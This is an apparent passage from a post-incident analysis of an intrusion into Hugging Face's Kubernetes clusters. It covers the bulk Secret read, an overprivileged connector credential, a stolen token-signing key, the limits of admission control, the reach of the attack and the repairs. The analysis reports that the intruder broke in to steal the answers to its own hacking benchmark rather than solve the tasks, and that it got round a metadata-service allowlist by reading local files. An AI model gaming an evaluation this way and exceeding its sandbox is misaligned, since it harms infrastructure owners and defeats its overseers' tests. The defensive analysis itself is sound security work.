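Between 20:23 and 21:32 UTC, the intruder read the cluster's Secrets with its root access and the tokens it had obtained. One object held 136 keys. Hugging Face attributed everything that followed to that one read, according to Delinea.

The harvested keys included the credential of an internal connector, a service that gave access to several clusters. All of those clusters accepted this credential, and Hugging Face had placed it in `system:masters`, a built-in Kubernetes group whose members can do anything in a cluster. At 22:43 UTC the intruder used it to gain full control of two clusters within one second, and went on to reach most of the clusters that accepted the credential.

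Admission control doesn't check reads, so it could not have blocked this read. It does check changes made by members of `system:masters`, but those members can also delete the policies and relabel the namespaces. If each cluster had used a separate credential, each stolen credential would have exposed only one cluster, and a credential with fewer rights would have exposed less of that cluster.

Splitting the large Secret would also have helped if each service's account could read only its own keys. Kubernetes suggests an alert on users who read many Secrets, but it might have missed this theft because reading all 136 keys took only one request.

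The intruder also stole two other keys. One let it connect its own devices to the company's Tailscale-based private network. Tailscale says the risk could have been reduced by workload identity federation, in which a program proves its identity instead of storing a long-lived key. The other was a private key for signing identity tokens, which the intruder used to issue itself valid tokens. Limiting a token's lifetime or audience does little against someone who can sign new ones. trackr.live recommends keeping such a key in a separate signing service that checks the contents of each token before signing it.

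### What the baseline level alone would have stopped

If every namespace had enforced baseline, the intruder could not have started its privileged pod, so it would probably not have become root on eleven nodes. It would still have had the database password from the worker's environment, which it could use without root.

The intruder would also have kept its permission to create pods throughout the cluster. Even the restricted level doesn't limit which Secrets a pod mounts. If the intruder had found the name of the Secret with 136 keys, it could have started an ordinary pod in the same namespace and read the keys. Pod specifications list the Secrets that pods use, and the intruder was already listing pods.

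A training cluster has the same problem with checkpoints. If someone stole a storage driver's token on Alice's cluster, and the driver could create pods in `team-a`, they could mount `base-checkpoint` in a pod that meets the restricted Pod Security Standard. The rule that accepts training pods only from approved controllers would reject that pod, because the storage driver isn't an approved controller. Protecting the weights therefore requires both that rule and a narrower role for the driver, while the baseline standard protects the node.

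A single refusal also might not have ended the intrusion. Early on, the intruder tried to make the worker fetch credentials from the metadata service over the network. An allowlist of addresses rejected every attempt, so the intruder made the worker read local files instead. The missing rules cover settings that mattered in a real attack, but one case can't show that a cluster with all of them would have kept this intruder out.

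### What the intruder reached

The intruder was looking for the solutions to its own test, and Hugging Face believes it broke in to steal them instead of solving the tasks. The only customer content it read was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to two collections of hacking tasks, ExploitGym and CyberGym. It also read records of search queries to the dataset server.

| System | What happened |
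|---|---|
| Internal dataset database | The intruder read it; Hugging Face found no changes and no sign of bulk copying |
| Internal source code | The intruder got write access and opened a pull request, but no change shipped |
| Main production database | Connection attempts timed out, because the network allowed only listed addresses |
| Cloud resources | The node role's policy denied every call that would have changed something |
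| Credential store and cluster keys | AWS denied 84 operations |
| Public models, datasets and packages | Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering |

The denied cloud calls show that the node role had few rights, but they are weaker evidence than they appear because the intruder made the destructive ones in a test mode that checks permissions without changing anything. Those calls would have done no damage even if AWS had allowed them.

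The lack of any report of stolen weights is weak evidence that they were well protected, because the intruder wasn't looking for them. An intruder with full control of a cluster can start a pod that uses any claim or service account in the cluster, so one that wanted private models would probably have had several ways to look for them. Whether it could have copied them would have depended on the storage permissions and how quickly someone noticed.

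The details of the Kubernetes settings come from Hugging Face, which had reason to be thorough but also to present the damage as limited. OpenAI's report supports the attribution. When noze wrote its summary, no outside investigator had confirmed the forensic findings.

### Repairs

Hugging Face didn't list the rules behind the stricter admission controls in its first disclosure. It also fixed the two flaws in its dataset pipeline and rebuilt the nodes that the intruder had taken over. Most of the repairs that Delinea takes from the later timeline concern credentials and networks:

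- Hugging Face blocked access to the metadata service from all pods.
- It replaced all the tokens and credentials that its infrastructure used, even on clusters that the intruder never entered.
- It moved more workloads to workload identity.
- It shut down the connector and began to rebuild it.
- It wiped one core cluster and built it again as a precaution.
- It committed to stricter limits on where a credential may be used from, and to alerts when someone uses one elsewhere.

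Replacing credentials on untouched clusters took a lot of work but was reasonable, because when several systems share a long-lived key, the company can't easily prove where an intruder used it. Narrow credentials reduce this work even if they don't prevent the break-in.

During the attack, Hugging Face's detection software connected the signals correctly but didn't rate the alert as serious enough to call the engineer on duty. Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that serious ones now reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

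Admission control can supply some of these alerts. An `audit: baseline` label on each namespace would have left a record of the privileged pod. A storage driver's account creating such a pod is unusual enough to justify calling someone at night. trackr.live suggests also watching for accounts that query the API server for their own permissions. Some legitimate tools do this routinely, so an administrator has to identify them before turning on the alert.
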